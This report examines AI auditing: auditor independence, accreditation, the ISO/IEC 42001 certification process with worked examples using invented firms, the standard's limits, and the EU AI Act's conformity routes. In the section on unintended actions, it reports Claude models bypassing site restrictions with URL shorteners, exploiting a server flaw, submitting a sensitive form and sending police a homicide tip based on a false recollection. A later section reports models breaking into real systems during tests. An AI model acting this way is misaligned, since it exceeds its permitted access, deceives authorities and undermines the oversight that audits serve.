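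Joining would be optional, however, so a developer that expected a bad report could decline. Customers or insurers could press it to join by refusing to deal with developers that had not joined. The clearinghouse would also need protection from political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists expects partisan influence over federal agencies to grow after recent Supreme Court decisions, which is partly why it wants private auditors to do the testing. An official who controlled the assignments could still send lenient auditors to favoured companies. Random selection among qualified firms, with a public record of each draw, would make that harder.

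Brundage and colleagues discuss several other sources of money, including industry levies, large business customers and insurers, but don't recommend one. An insurer that covers Larkfield wants an accurate estimate of the risk, since it pays when things go wrong. But it only has reason to care about losses it has insured. If Sortwell's software unfairly rejects a job applicant who never finds out, the insurer pays nothing. Two of the co-authors work for AI Underwriting Company, which would probably benefit if insurers had a larger role in AI auditing.

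### Accreditation and professional qualifications

Accreditation is a way to check that auditors are competent. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked on AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how to apply these requirements and who should award the credentials. Some doubted that certification would make practice consistent enough to improve results. Groves and colleagues recommend modular qualifications, since auditing lending software requires different knowledge from auditing social media. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a basic grade of accreditation with endorsements for specialisms such as biosecurity. They also propose training academics to increase the supply of auditors.

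Assurance firms have a commercial reason to support stricter rules for auditors. Desai complains that the voluntary accord on AI between the White House and leading developers calls for outside assessments without defining who is qualified or what independence requires. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules would handicap its unaccredited competitors. Her criticism is still sound, but some requirements might mainly keep new firms out rather than make audits more reliable.

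Groves and colleagues suggest that, where no law requires an audit, assurance providers should explain how their services help clients win business as well as make them accountable. This would probably increase demand, but it could also worsen the underlying problem, because a client who buys an audit to win customers will be unhappy with one that drives customers away.

### An overseer for AI auditors

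Accreditation tests whether a firm can do good work, but someone also has to check the work itself. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit overseer modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards for auditors, inspect their work, impose fines and withdraw credentials, and a government would give final approval to its standards. As a private body, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it recruit experts whom AI companies also want. In the example above, inspections would raise the 2% chance of discovery, and the firm would have more to lose if the truth came out because it could lose its credentials.

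The American model does not solve the problem of companies paying their own auditors. The PCAOB can only decide who may audit public companies, and investigate and fine those auditors. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. If an AI overseer let developers select their own auditors, it would have to catch misconduct after it happened.

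The overseer could also fall under the influence of the industry or a government. Brundage and colleagues want a substantial share of its board to come from outside both AI and auditing, and would let several governments appoint and remove members. Several co-authors have an interest in the proposal because they work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research. Wider auditing could bring those organisations more work, although the overseer would also be able to punish them.

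### Legal protection for auditors

An honest auditor may also fear a lawsuit. If an adverse report lowered Larkfield's share price, Larkfield could claim losses hundreds of times larger than the audit fee. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will therefore decline to examine the riskiest systems. They propose a "safe harbour", a legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices.

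Complete immunity would be a mistake because it would also protect careless auditors. NTIA notes that financial auditors can be liable for false assurance. That threat gives them a reason to check their work. Brundage and colleagues would therefore make the protection conditional. They also want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible for harm within the scope of an audit. A reasonable rule might protect an auditor who reports a fault on good evidence and turns out to be wrong, but not one who certifies a test that nobody ran.

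Developers can provide some of this protection without waiting for legislation. Larkfield could publish rules for testing its models and promise not to suspend the accounts of people who follow them, or retaliate in other ways.

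## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and how a certificate is issued

Firms that certify management systems already work under some of the rules that researchers want for auditors of frontier AI. To gain accreditation, they must employ qualified auditors, keep consulting separate from certification and let an outside body inspect their work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, extended this arrangement to AI. It applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems. The standard sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, but it does not limit, for example, how unfairly a hiring tool may rank people.

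### The seven clauses

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, use the same clause numbers and titles, so a company that already follows one of them can reuse procedures such as internal audits. DQS, a German certification body, summarises the later clauses in its overview.

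| Clause | What the organisation must do | What Sortwell could show an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role, the issues that affect it and whose requirements it will address; write down the scope | A scope statement that names the ranking software |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy; make someone responsible for conformity and for reporting to top management | The policy and the job descriptions |
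| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria and objectives; design the risk and impact assessments; choose controls | A risk treatment plan and a Statement of Applicability |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff, communication and control of documents | Training records and dated versions of procedures |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned work and the assessments | Completed assessments, test results and release records |
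| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews | Monitoring data, an internal audit report and minutes |
| 10. Improvement | Correct nonconformities, remove their causes and keep improving | A log of problems and what staff did about them |

Sortwell designs its risk and impact assessments under clause 6 and carries them out under clause 8.

The AI policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. Sortwell could write one in an afternoon, so an auditor will learn more from the records under clauses 8 to 10, which show whether staff follow the policy.

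### Assessing risks and effects on people

For the risk assessment, Sortwell first sets criteria for which risks it will accept. It then identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and their consequences for the company, individuals and society, compares the results with its criteria, and ranks the risks by priority. Repeated assessments must be able to produce consistent, valid and comparable results, but the company chooses its own scale.

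Suppose Sortwell rates likelihood and harm from 1 to 5, multiplies the two, and accepts any risk that scores below 10. It gives the risk of ranking older applicants unfairly a 4 for likelihood and a 4 for harm:

4 × 4 = 16.

The risk is too high, so Sortwell decides to compare shortlisting rates by age before every release. It expects this to reduce the likelihood to 2:

2 × 4 = 8.

Management must approve the treatment plan and formally accept the remaining risk. Both likelihood ratings are the company's own estimates, and an auditor can ask what evidence supports the drop from 4 to 2.

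In the AI system impact assessment, Sortwell has to consider how its software could affect individuals, groups and society when customers use it as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. For example, a busy recruiter might reject everyone below the top ten without reading their applications. The assessment must take account of the place and setting in which customers use the software, so one written for software firms may not be adequate for a hospital. Sortwell must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment, but it decides whether to show them to applicants or customers. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the standard has no scoring rule that turns the results into duties.

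### The 38 controls and the Statement of Applicability

A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a test before release or a rule about who may approve a release. In *ISO 42001*, Sigman (2025) counts 38 controls under nine objectives in Annex A of the standard. They cover AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for people outside the company, the use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls.

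Companies do not have to adopt all 38. Sortwell first works out which controls its own risks call for, then compares them with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed a necessary one. It can add controls of its own. It records the outcome in the Statement of Applicability, a document that lists the necessary controls and gives a reason for each inclusion or exclusion. A company may exclude a control if, for instance, its risk assessment shows no need for it. Part of Sortwell's statement might look like this:

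| Control | Source | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the quality of training data | Annex A | Included | Past applications may contain too few people from some groups |
| Agree responsibilities with suppliers | Annex A | Included | The software relies on Larkfield's model |
| Set rules for the company's own use of AI | Annex A | Excluded | The scope covers only the software that Sortwell sells |
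| Compare shortlisting rates by age before each release | Sortwell | Included | An earlier audit found a ratio of 0.70 |

If an auditor learns that Sortwell's engineers use an AI assistant to write the ranking software, the exclusion no longer sounds reasonable, because their use of AI affects a product within the scope. Sortwell would then have to give a better reason for the exclusion or include the control.

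A buyer can learn a lot from the Statement of Applicability because it shows what the company decided not to do. But the company has to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so the hospital group should ask for the statement before signing a contract.

### Scope and internal audit

Sortwell first decides what to certify. According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the scope can be a single department of a larger organisation. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a certificate covering four named AI services, including Amazon Bedrock and Amazon Transcribe. Sortwell chooses "development, supply and support of applicant-ranking software" as its scope, which covers what the hospital group wants to buy.

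Sortwell then runs the system long enough to produce records and carries out an internal audit. It can use its own staff or hire an outsider. The auditor finds that two new engineers never had the required training. Sortwell trains them, and its directors discuss the audit at a management review. A certification body will want to see evidence of all this.

Some companies also pay for a readiness assessment, a rehearsal that looks for gaps before the formal audit. It is optional.

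### Stage 1 and stage 2

The certification audit has two stages, which Tamura (2025) describes from the auditor's side in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Tamura and Sigman are managers at Schellman, the assessment firm Desai runs.

Stage 1 usually takes one or two days. The auditors check whether Sortwell has designed a management system that could meet the standard. They read the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risks and impacts, and the Statement of Applicability, and they meet the people responsible for the system. They question the exclusion about the company's own use of AI and report it as an "area of concern". If Sortwell doesn't fix it before stage 2, it may become a formal nonconformity.

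The gap between the stages is typically four to twelve weeks. If it exceeds six months, the auditors may have to repeat stage 1.

At stage 2 the auditors examine whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and collect records. Tamura estimates that this stage takes three to nine days or more, and Sigman estimates one to three weeks, depending on the scope. The auditors might pick a risk from Sortwell's list, find the control meant to reduce it, and ask an engineer to show when the team last used that control.

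### A missing assessment

Sortwell's procedure requires a new impact assessment whenever a release changes how the software evaluates applicants. The auditors select four releases from the past year and find assessments for all but version 4.3, which changed how the software reads qualifications from CVs. The engineer in charge says the team treated the change as a bug fix.

The auditors record a nonconformity because Sortwell did not carry out an assessment that its own procedure and the standard required. They do not need to show that version 4.3 harmed anyone.

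Sortwell corrects the error by carrying out the missing assessment, finds that the new version might misread foreign nursing diplomas, and arranges a test. But ISO/IEC define corrective action as removing the cause of a nonconformity to stop it from happening again, and a late assessment would not stop the next team from making the same mistake. Sortwell finds that its procedure never explained which changes require an assessment. It writes a definition with examples and changes its release software so that nobody can publish a new version until someone has recorded whether it needs an assessment. It also checks the year's other "bug fixes" and finds one that needed an assessment.

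Sortwell sends the auditors both assessments, the revised procedure, and the record of its next release. That record is the best evidence that the correction works, because it shows staff following the new rule.

### The certificate and later checks

The audit team recommends certification, but the certification body makes the decision separately. Auditdata (2026) is an example of a certificate, issued to a Danish company of that name. Its scope is the use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, as well as consulting and internal processes. It gives the date and version of the Statement of Applicability and states that the certificate does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services. The on-site audit ended on 2 April 2026, the decision followed a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027.

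A certificate lasts three years if the company passes a surveillance audit each year. These audits take about a third as long as the initial one. The auditors concentrate on operation, evaluation and improvement, and check a sample of the Annex A controls. At Sortwell, they would probably check whether the new release rule still works. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. After three years, a company needs another full audit to renew the certificate.

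### Who checks the certification body

The certification body audits Sortwell for its certificate, and an accreditation body assesses the certification body. BSI, a British certification body, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands. Accreditation bodies in different countries recognise one another's work through an arrangement run by Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI), which has taken over from the International Accreditation Forum.

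NABCB, India's accreditation body, reviews a certification body's documents using a long form, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certification body first fills it in as a self-assessment checklist, entering the procedure that meets each requirement. Outside assessors from NABCB then mark "yes" or "no" and add comments. According to Sigman, accreditation also involves a witness audit, in which the accreditation body watches the certification body audit a client, and the assessment is repeated every year.

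Many of the requirements on NABCB's form concern conflicts of interest. A certification body must not offer consulting on management systems or suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper if a client hired a particular consultant. People who have advised a client should stay out of that client's audit for at least two years. Sortwell still chooses and pays its certification body.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

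Most of those rules apply to certification of any management system. In July 2025 ISO and IEC added rules specific to AI in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), usually known as ISO/IEC 42006. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- four or more years of full-time practical work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work related to AI;
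- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- experience from at least ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years.

One year of AI-related work is not much experience for judging a complicated model. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring the team as a whole to understand the client's technology and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system. A team leader normally needs experience from three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but few people had that when the standard came out. Three information-security audits count instead for up to two years after the year of publication.

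The ban on consulting is also wider for AI. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not outsource the certification audit or carry out its clients' internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". Its staff can teach public courses if they give only general information.

Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. Suppose Sortwell's contract with Larkfield prevents Sortwell from sharing test results for Larkfield's model. The certification body has to decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without those results. If it can't, the audit must wait until the companies agree on access.

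An unaccredited firm can still sell Sortwell a document that looks much the same. But no accreditation body will have watched the firm's auditors at work or checked whether they have the required experience, and the firm may have designed the procedures it certifies. Sigman, whose firm sells accredited certificates, reports that one organisation claimed to have the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft was officially out, which confused buyers about what a certificate meant. The hospital group should check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, since a firm may be accredited only for another standard.

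### Audit days and cost

ISO/IEC 42006 also sets rules for calculating audit time. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, attributes the following figures to that standard. Sensiba uses "producer" for an organisation responsible for an AI product's whole life cycle, from design to deployment.

| People working on AI | Producer | Developer, provider or user | Several roles |
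|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 6 days | 11.5 days |
| 86–125 | 12 days | 8 days | 16 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

These are auditor days, so two auditors working for three days use six. The headcount includes contractors and people who manage AI risks, and part-time work counts in proportion. If Sortwell has 30 people who work on AI full-time and 20 who spend half their time on it, the total is

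30 + (20 × 0.5) = 40.

As a producer, Sortwell would need 8.5 days. If it also counts as a user of AI, it has several roles and needs 11.5. With two surveillance audits at a third of that time, the three-year total is

11.5 + 3.8 + 3.8 = 19.1 days.

Ireland's national standards body, NSAI, bases audit time on the number of staff involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts it by a percentage for factors such as complex systems, sensitive uses, regulated sectors and reliance on other companies. An audit of hiring software built on another company's model would probably take extra days.

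NSAI and DQS quote a price for each client, and the number of audit days is a better basis for comparing quotes than an average price from a consultant's website. At an invented rate of $2,000 a day, Sortwell's three-year cycle would cost about $38,000 before travel and other fees. If a rival firm offers to do the initial audit in four days, Sortwell should ask how it arrived at that number. The audit fee also excludes the time Sortwell's staff spend writing procedures, assessing risks and collecting records. AIQI Consortium, an industry group, describes that time as substantial.

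### How many organisations have a certificate

The best source on uptake is the ISO Survey, which counts valid certificates from accredited certification bodies. The 2025 edition, released in autumn 2026, was the first to include ISO/IEC 42001. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards covered on 31 December 2025. The three standards with the most certificates, on quality, environmental management and workplace safety, account for about 2.95 million. All the others, including long-established ones such as information security, have roughly 330,000 between them, so ISO/IEC 42001 can have only a small share of the total.

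Far more organisations are interested in ISO/IEC 42001 than are certified to it. BSI reported in March 2026 that 26% of organisations in its research were taking steps to align with the standard. That figure is self-reported, and "taking steps" could mean anything from buying a copy of the standard to booking a stage 2 audit.

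## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does and does not show

Suppose Sortwell passes its audit and puts an ISO/IEC 42001 badge on its website. The hospital group can conclude that, as far as the auditors' samples showed, Sortwell's management system met the standard within the stated scope on the dates of the audit. The certificate is better evidence than a self-assessment checklist because an outsider did the checking, but it shows less than many people who see the badge will assume.

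Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification can fail. A certified company may not meet the criteria, for instance because its staff ignore its written procedures. Or it may meet every criterion without achieving the scheme's goals. Better auditors can catch more of the ignored procedures, but they can't make up for criteria that leave out what the buyer cares about.

### No minimum accuracy, fairness or safety

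ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a pass mark for AI systems. Manimbo (2026) writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* that the standard "does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches". Manimbo runs the AI and ISO services at Schellman, so he has no commercial reason to downplay the standard. IBM, which holds a certificate, describes the stress tests on its Granite models as going "beyond certification requirements".

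The company decides which risks to accept, and the auditors check whether it follows that decision. Suppose Pellworth, an invented competitor of Sortwell, also holds a certificate. Both companies measure how often their software ranks a qualified applicant so low that no recruiter will read the application. Sortwell's managers tolerate more of these errors than Pellworth's do because they expect recruiters to search further down the list.

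| | Sortwell | Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
| Highest error rate the company accepts | 5% | 0.5% |
| Error rate in its latest tests | 4% | 0.4% |
| Qualified applicants missed out of 500 | 20 | 2 |
| Within the company's own limit? | Yes | Yes |

Both companies can pass. The auditors would ask how each chose its limit, whether it measures errors consistently, and whether management formally accepted the remaining risk. They could object if Sortwell's limit conflicted with a law or contract it had committed to follow, but the standard does not require Sortwell to match Pellworth's limit.

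The stricter company could even do worse in an audit. Suppose Pellworth releases a new version of its software without the approval that its own procedure requires. The auditors would record a nonconformity, even if this version misses only 1% of qualified applicants, or five in 500, while Sortwell's misses twenty. To compare two certified suppliers, a buyer needs their limits and test results, which don't appear on a certificate.

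It makes sense that the standard sets no numerical limits, because it applies to both film recommendations and tumour detection, and no single error rate would suit both. Cihon and colleagues warn that uniform criteria can ignore local circumstances, and they advise certification schemes to emphasise governance because technical criteria need frequent updates. Somebody else then has to set the limit, and if no law does, the hospital group should write one into its contract.

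### Which products the certificate covers

Organisations can scope their certification "as they see fit", according to Manimbo. A company can therefore start with its riskiest product and add others later, or certify a product that few customers use and advertise the result under the company's name. The sample wording in Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* also specifies the company's role, such as provider of an AI product, so a buyer should check which product and role the certificate covers.

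Several companies that develop or sell access to leading AI models have obtained certificates, and they describe the scope differently. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. The announcement lists no products or activities and directs readers to Anthropic's Trust Center for the certificate.

According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, the certificate covers the company's consumer and business products and models, in its role as an AI producer and provider. This scope is broad, but it leaves some doubt about models that only OpenAI's own staff use. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which of three audit frameworks cover each of eight business products, and two of the products are covered by only two frameworks. The table doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001, so it can't show whether the AI certificate covers a particular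 product.

Microsoft names the products its certifications cover. One certification applies to Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*. Another covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, which include OpenAI models offered through Microsoft's cloud. AWS also named the four services on its 2024 certificate. These short lists cover less than OpenAI's sentence, but a buyer can quickly check whether a product is included.

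Marketing can make these certificates sound like product tests. Microsoft announced that its certification showed the Azure models and Security Copilot "are validated by an independent third party", but the third party had audited how Microsoft manages them. Anthropic more accurately claimed independent validation of its "framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". OpenAI displays its ISO 42001 badge under the heading "Our accreditations" beside four others, one of which is for a self-assessment.

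A supplier's certificate does not extend to its customers. Microsoft tells customers who want their own certificate that they may use Microsoft's as part of their assessment, but must hire an assessor to examine their own controls and Copilot setup. Similarly, a certificate held by Larkfield would not be evidence of how Sortwell uses Larkfield's model to rank nurses.

### Samples, gaps and unpublished findings

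Auditors examine a sample of the company's records, so they can miss a fault even when it is within the scope. Sortwell's auditors looked at four releases and found that one lacked an impact assessment. Sortwell later found another. Suppose it had made 40 releases that year and those were the only two faulty ones. If the auditors chose four at random, they would miss both whenever both were among the 36 releases left out. The chance of that is

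(36 ÷ 40) × (35 ÷ 39) = 0.81.

The auditors would therefore have found nothing wrong with Sortwell's impact assessments four times out of five. They could improve their chances of finding a problem by reading the full list of releases and choosing those that look most likely to cause trouble, such as a "bug fix" that changes how the software reads qualifications. But an initial audit of 11.5 auditor days leaves little time for any one procedure.

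The yearly gap between audits creates a different problem. An auditor who arrives in April can review the previous twelve months if staff kept records, but customers have already relied on the certificate for that year. If Sortwell's release procedure broke down in June, ten months of new versions could reach hospitals before any outsider asked about it. Cihon and colleagues cite research that favours continuous assessment, and assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. An annual audit involves some independent evidence-gathering but little continuous assessment.

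Outsiders usually see very little of what the auditors found. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, keeps a public registry in which companies list their security and AI assessments. The ISO/IEC 42001 entry in the alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard in general terms but does not give the scope, the certification body or any findings. Microsoft, by contrast, offers both its certificate and its audit report through an online portal.

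Such reports would help buyers more than another certificate. A company that fixed the causes of three faults its auditors found may be a safer choice than one whose auditors found none in a two-day visit, but their certificates look the same.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, about 21 months after announcing its certificate, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged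 to US federal, state and local government agencies.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September, but the White House referred to "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

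The incidents don't prove that Schellman was wrong to issue the certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not guarantee that a company's models will never misbehave. To show a nonconformity, an auditor would need to establish that the certificate's scope included these evaluations and that Anthropic had broken a requirement. For example, Anthropic might never have assessed the risk of giving models live web access, or staff might have skipped a control that the company's own procedures called for. Anthropic's report describes what the models did, which is not enough to decide either point.

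The certificate also could not have ruled out the incidents. The initial audit took place before January 2025, and Anthropic found the cases in late September 2026. Any surveillance audits in between would have examined a sample of procedures and records, which might not have included the incidents. Even if a thorough audit the day before the homicide tip had found that staff followed a sensible procedure for web-connected tests, Claude could still have submitted the form.

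The certificate may be more useful at the next surveillance audit, if the evaluations are within its scope. The auditors can ask when staff first had evidence of these actions, why monitoring did not reveal them sooner, and who approved live web access. They can also ask whether cutting that access fixed the cause of the actions or only removed the opportunity for them. If Anthropic could not show that it had investigated, that would be a nonconformity, whatever the real-world impact.

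### Does certification improve companies or attract good ones?

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have much of a track record, but similar standards have existed for decades. ISO 14001, on environmental management, dates from 1996. Researchers can compare the pollution of certified and uncertified factories, though a simple comparison can be misleading because well-run factories may be more likely to seek a certificate.

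Suppose the factories that go on to get certified start out breaking pollution rules 10% of the time, while other factories break them 20% of the time. A few years later the figures are 7% and 19%. The certified factories are now 12 percentage points better, but they were already 10 points better before anyone audited them. Their additional improvement is

(10 − 7) − (20 − 19) = 2 points.

Even those two points may not be due to the certificate. A factory might have hired a good environmental manager who tightened the procedures and also applied for certification.

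Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, tried to address both problems. They studied about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and measured how long each one was out of compliance with government regulations. According to their analysis, certified facilities had better compliance records than they would have had without joining ISO 14001. The result held after they accounted for each facility's compliance history and for the possibility that its performance had influenced its decision to join.

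The study had no direct evidence of why certification helped. It suggests that outside audits discourage deliberate violations, while the management system reduces violations caused by not knowing the rules. State and federal regulators interviewed for the study thought well of the standard, though a Wisconsin official said very few would give certified facilities "an auto pass".

*Covenants with weak swords*, by the same two researchers, looked at pollution itself at more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The "weak swords" are the environmental standard's weak monitoring and sanctions, so the finding is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001.

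Nemati, Zheng and Hu, however, list four studies in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* that found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance. They suggest that some heavy polluters get certified to ease public pressure and attract fewer inspections, in which case a certificate might have little effect on pollution or even accompany an increase. If so, the companies that seek certification include some of the worst as well as some of the best, and an average could hide very different results.

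Cihon and colleagues read the research more favourably. They cite studies in which certified companies were more likely to have environmental management practices, and companies with those practices performed better. They also note that the same company may adopt some requirements seriously and others only for show, and that some studies found that firms with higher revenues adopted them more seriously. A small certified company with no spare staff may deserve a closer look.

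Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* compared companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard, with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. The survival result is the most striking and the easiest to doubt, because owners who expect to close next year are unlikely to pay for a certificate, and matching companies on their past records may not reveal such plans. The injury results were much less impressive, but they deserve more weight from a buyer who wants to know whether certification protects people.

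ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is more closely related to the AI standard than ISO 14001 is, but its effects are harder to measure. If certification improves monitoring, a company could detect more breaches even as it becomes safer. A study that counted only reported breaches would then wrongly conclude that the company had become less safe.

AI incidents raise the same difficulty. The public knows about Claude's homicide tip because Anthropic investigated its models' actions and published its findings. A developer that did not disclose its incidents would have a better record by a simple count of public incidents.

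Researchers have also had little time to study ISO/IEC 42001. A study like the one by Potoski and Prakash would need several years of records from before and after certification, a comparison group, and an outcome measured the same way at every company. American regulators already kept compliance records on factories with and without certificates, but most AI systems have no equivalent records. Certified companies could make a good start by publishing error rates for the same product over several years, including the years before the first audit.

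More fundamentally, the older results may not carry over because Potoski and Prakash measured whether ISO 14001 helped companies obey limits that the government had set, while Sortwell and Pellworth set their own. A management system that helps Sortwell stay within its limit will do little for the 20 qualified applicants that the limit allows it to miss.

### The case for certification

The standard's defenders argue that many AI failures begin with the organisation. Manimbo mentions unclear accountability, weak oversight, gaps in data management and a lack of continuing monitoring. Testing the model more thoroughly may not help then, because nobody is responsible for acting on the results.

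In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Claude's instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner, the environment was connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic was testing the models without the safeguards it adds to public versions, which it said would have blocked the behaviour.

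This is the sort of mistake a management system should prevent. Annex A includes controls for relations with suppliers, and a sensible procedure would name the person who must confirm that a test environment is isolated before testing starts. But Anthropic had announced its certificate 18 months before it disclosed the misunderstanding. Perhaps the arrangement with the partner was outside the certificate's scope, the procedure was poor, or somebody failed to follow it. The case supports the claim that organisational mistakes matter and shows that a certified company can still make them.

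The standard can also help staff who take on fairness work without much support from their employers, as many of the practitioners Madaio and colleagues worked with did. If Sortwell's managers refuse to pay for the age comparisons in their own risk treatment plan, an engineer can point out that the auditors will ask for the results in April. That gives her more influence than a statement of principles would, although the managers could respond by changing the plan.

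The records may be the most valuable part. Suppose a nurse with a foreign diploma complains in 2028 that Sortwell's software rejected her unfairly a year earlier. If Sortwell has kept its release records, test results and impact assessments, an auditor can establish which version ranked her, whether the company knew that version might misread her diploma, and who approved the release. Without them, the auditor might have only the current version to test. Sortwell bought the certificate to reassure customers, but the nurse could also use these records to show that the company had ignored a warning, which might help hold it responsible.

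However, Sortwell's staff write most of these records, so an auditor should compare them with system logs or customers' data where possible. If Sortwell's limit was 5% and a careful competitor would have chosen 0.5%, the records would be good evidence that Sortwell had followed a careless plan. Manimbo's description of certification as "objective evidence of due diligence and reasonable care" would then be too generous.

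The research on ISO 14001 moderately supports this defence. It suggests that outside audits and clear procedures may reduce violations caused by ignorance or neglect, though the studies disagree and none concerns AI. Manimbo does not say how many AI failures have organisational causes, and his firm sells the certificates. It is reasonable to expect certification to help most with forgotten steps and confusion about who is responsible, as in the July incidents.

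Claude's use of URL shorteners to get around a restriction is a harder case. Anthropic's staff decided what access the models had, and a management system can improve decisions like that. But someone has to test a model to discover that it will look for a way around the restriction.

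## Product certification and conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

In product certification, the assessor checks the AI system itself against requirements that are the same for every company. Suppose a scheme for hiring software allowed it to miss at most 1% of qualified applicants. Pellworth's software, which misses 0.4%, would pass and Sortwell's, which misses 4%, would fail, even though both companies hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and stay within the limits they set for themselves.

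A product certificate covers the version the assessor tested. A kettle certifier tests a few samples, then checks that the factory keeps making the same kettle. That check is easy for software because copies are identical, but Sortwell may release forty versions in a year. A software certification scheme therefore needs a rule about which changes require a new test.

Product certifiers also need different skills from management-system certifiers. Accreditation bodies usually assess product certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065 and management-system certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone does not establish that a body can assess technical systems. All four authors work at Germany's national accreditation body.

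The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes most of its methods from European product law. It applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems and sell them under their own names. Providers outside the EU must also comply if they sell there, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Only providers of "high-risk" systems must complete a conformity assessment before selling them.

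### Most listed uses need no outside assessor

An AI system can be high-risk if its use falls into one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III, or if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs third-party assessment under one of the product laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who assesses which systems. Notified bodies, organisations that EU member states designate for this work, carry out the third-party assessments.

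| High-risk system | Route | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition (Annex III, point 1) | The provider may choose if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise it must use a notified body | Sometimes |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, justice and elections (points 2–8) | Internal control by the provider | No |
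| Safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | The product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Often |
| Safety components of vehicles, aircraft and machinery (Annex I, Section B) | The product's own law, once the EU has added AI requirements to it | Depends on that law |

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Where suitable standards are missing, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead.

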